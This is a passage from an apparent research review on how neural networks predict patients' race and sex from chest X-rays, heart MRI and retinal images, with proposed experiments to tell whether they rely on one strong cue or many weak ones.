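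Race classifiers that depend mainly on anatomy should also work abroad. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, trained networks on three American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on seven from Brazil, Spain, India, Japan, China and Vietnam. Networks that predicted sex kept an AUC above 0.90 on most of the foreign collections, but the predictions of race differed greatly from those expected from national censuses. The comparison is crude for Brazil and Spain, where hospital patients may not resemble the population. It is more convincing for the four Asian countries, where over 99% of people would count as Asian in the American census. Unfamiliar scanners alone probably do not explain the discrepancy, because the networks that predicted sex performed well on the same images. But "Asian" patients in American hospitals may also differ from patients in India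 or Japan in ancestry, diet and health.

*RadDiff* (2026) tried to put the cues into words with a system that describes how two sets of medical images differ. The researchers gave it X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. It found several differences, including a marked one in how often the X-rays were reported as normal, and the paper concludes that factors unrelated to biology largely drive the predictions. Altering these features in the images would show whether the classifier uses them.

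Heart scans gave a more definite location for the information networks use to predict race. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), networks predicted whether patients were Black or White from a single magnetic resonance image. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and flaws in the image, which are candidate features that people can at least name. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and was lower when they cropped the images tightly around it.

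These results do not show that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on race. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze them, and trained a probe to predict race from their activations. The probe reached only 0.64 on X-rays from the same source as the training images and 0.62 on a collection from another hospital. The groups and training methods differ from those of Gichoya and colleagues, but the gap between the two studies' results suggests that most of the available signal was either missing from these activations or hard to extract. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the probe's score on the other hospital's collection to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. It did not change the probe's score on X-rays from the original source.

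### Telling many weak cues from one strong one

We would expect one candidate after another to fail if a network adds up many weak cues, but also if it uses one strong cue that nobody has tried. The poor results from body size, breast density and disease labels are evidence against those three, but they do not make an untested cue any less likely.

Researchers can test a suspected property more strictly by matching men and women whose retinas have the same value of it, then measuring how well the network still tells them apart. The AUC should fall to about 0.5 if the network relied on that property alone, but hardly change if the property was one of a hundred weak cues. Gichoya and colleagues did a similar test for race prediction using body-mass index, and the AUC remained between 0.92 and 0.99 within each weight group. Matching on several properties at once would show how much of the signal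 they explain together.

To test for cues that no one has named, researchers could train separate networks on different parts of the same image and compare their errors within each sex. A single strong cue visible in both parts should make both networks misclassify the same people. If the errors are unrelated, the networks cannot be relying on the same cue, and averaging their scores should improve accuracy a great deal.

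A rough version of this test uses both eyes of one person. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC for sex of 0.93 with one eye and 0.95 with the average of both. If the errors had been independent and the scores normally distributed, the average should have reached 0.98. The smaller gain implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors. Much of what misleads the network is therefore common to both eyes, but it could be one property or many, since a person's two eyes are alike in most respects.

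Editing the images could separate those possibilities. Researchers would change one property, such as the darkness of the ring around the optic disc, by the usual difference between men and women and measure how much the network's score changed. A strong cue would move the score most of the way from female to male, while a weak cue would move it only slightly. A program could also search for edits that reverse the network's answer, and people could then try to describe what had changed. The edits would also have to work on independently trained networks, to rule out quirks of a single network like those in Nakkiran's attacks.
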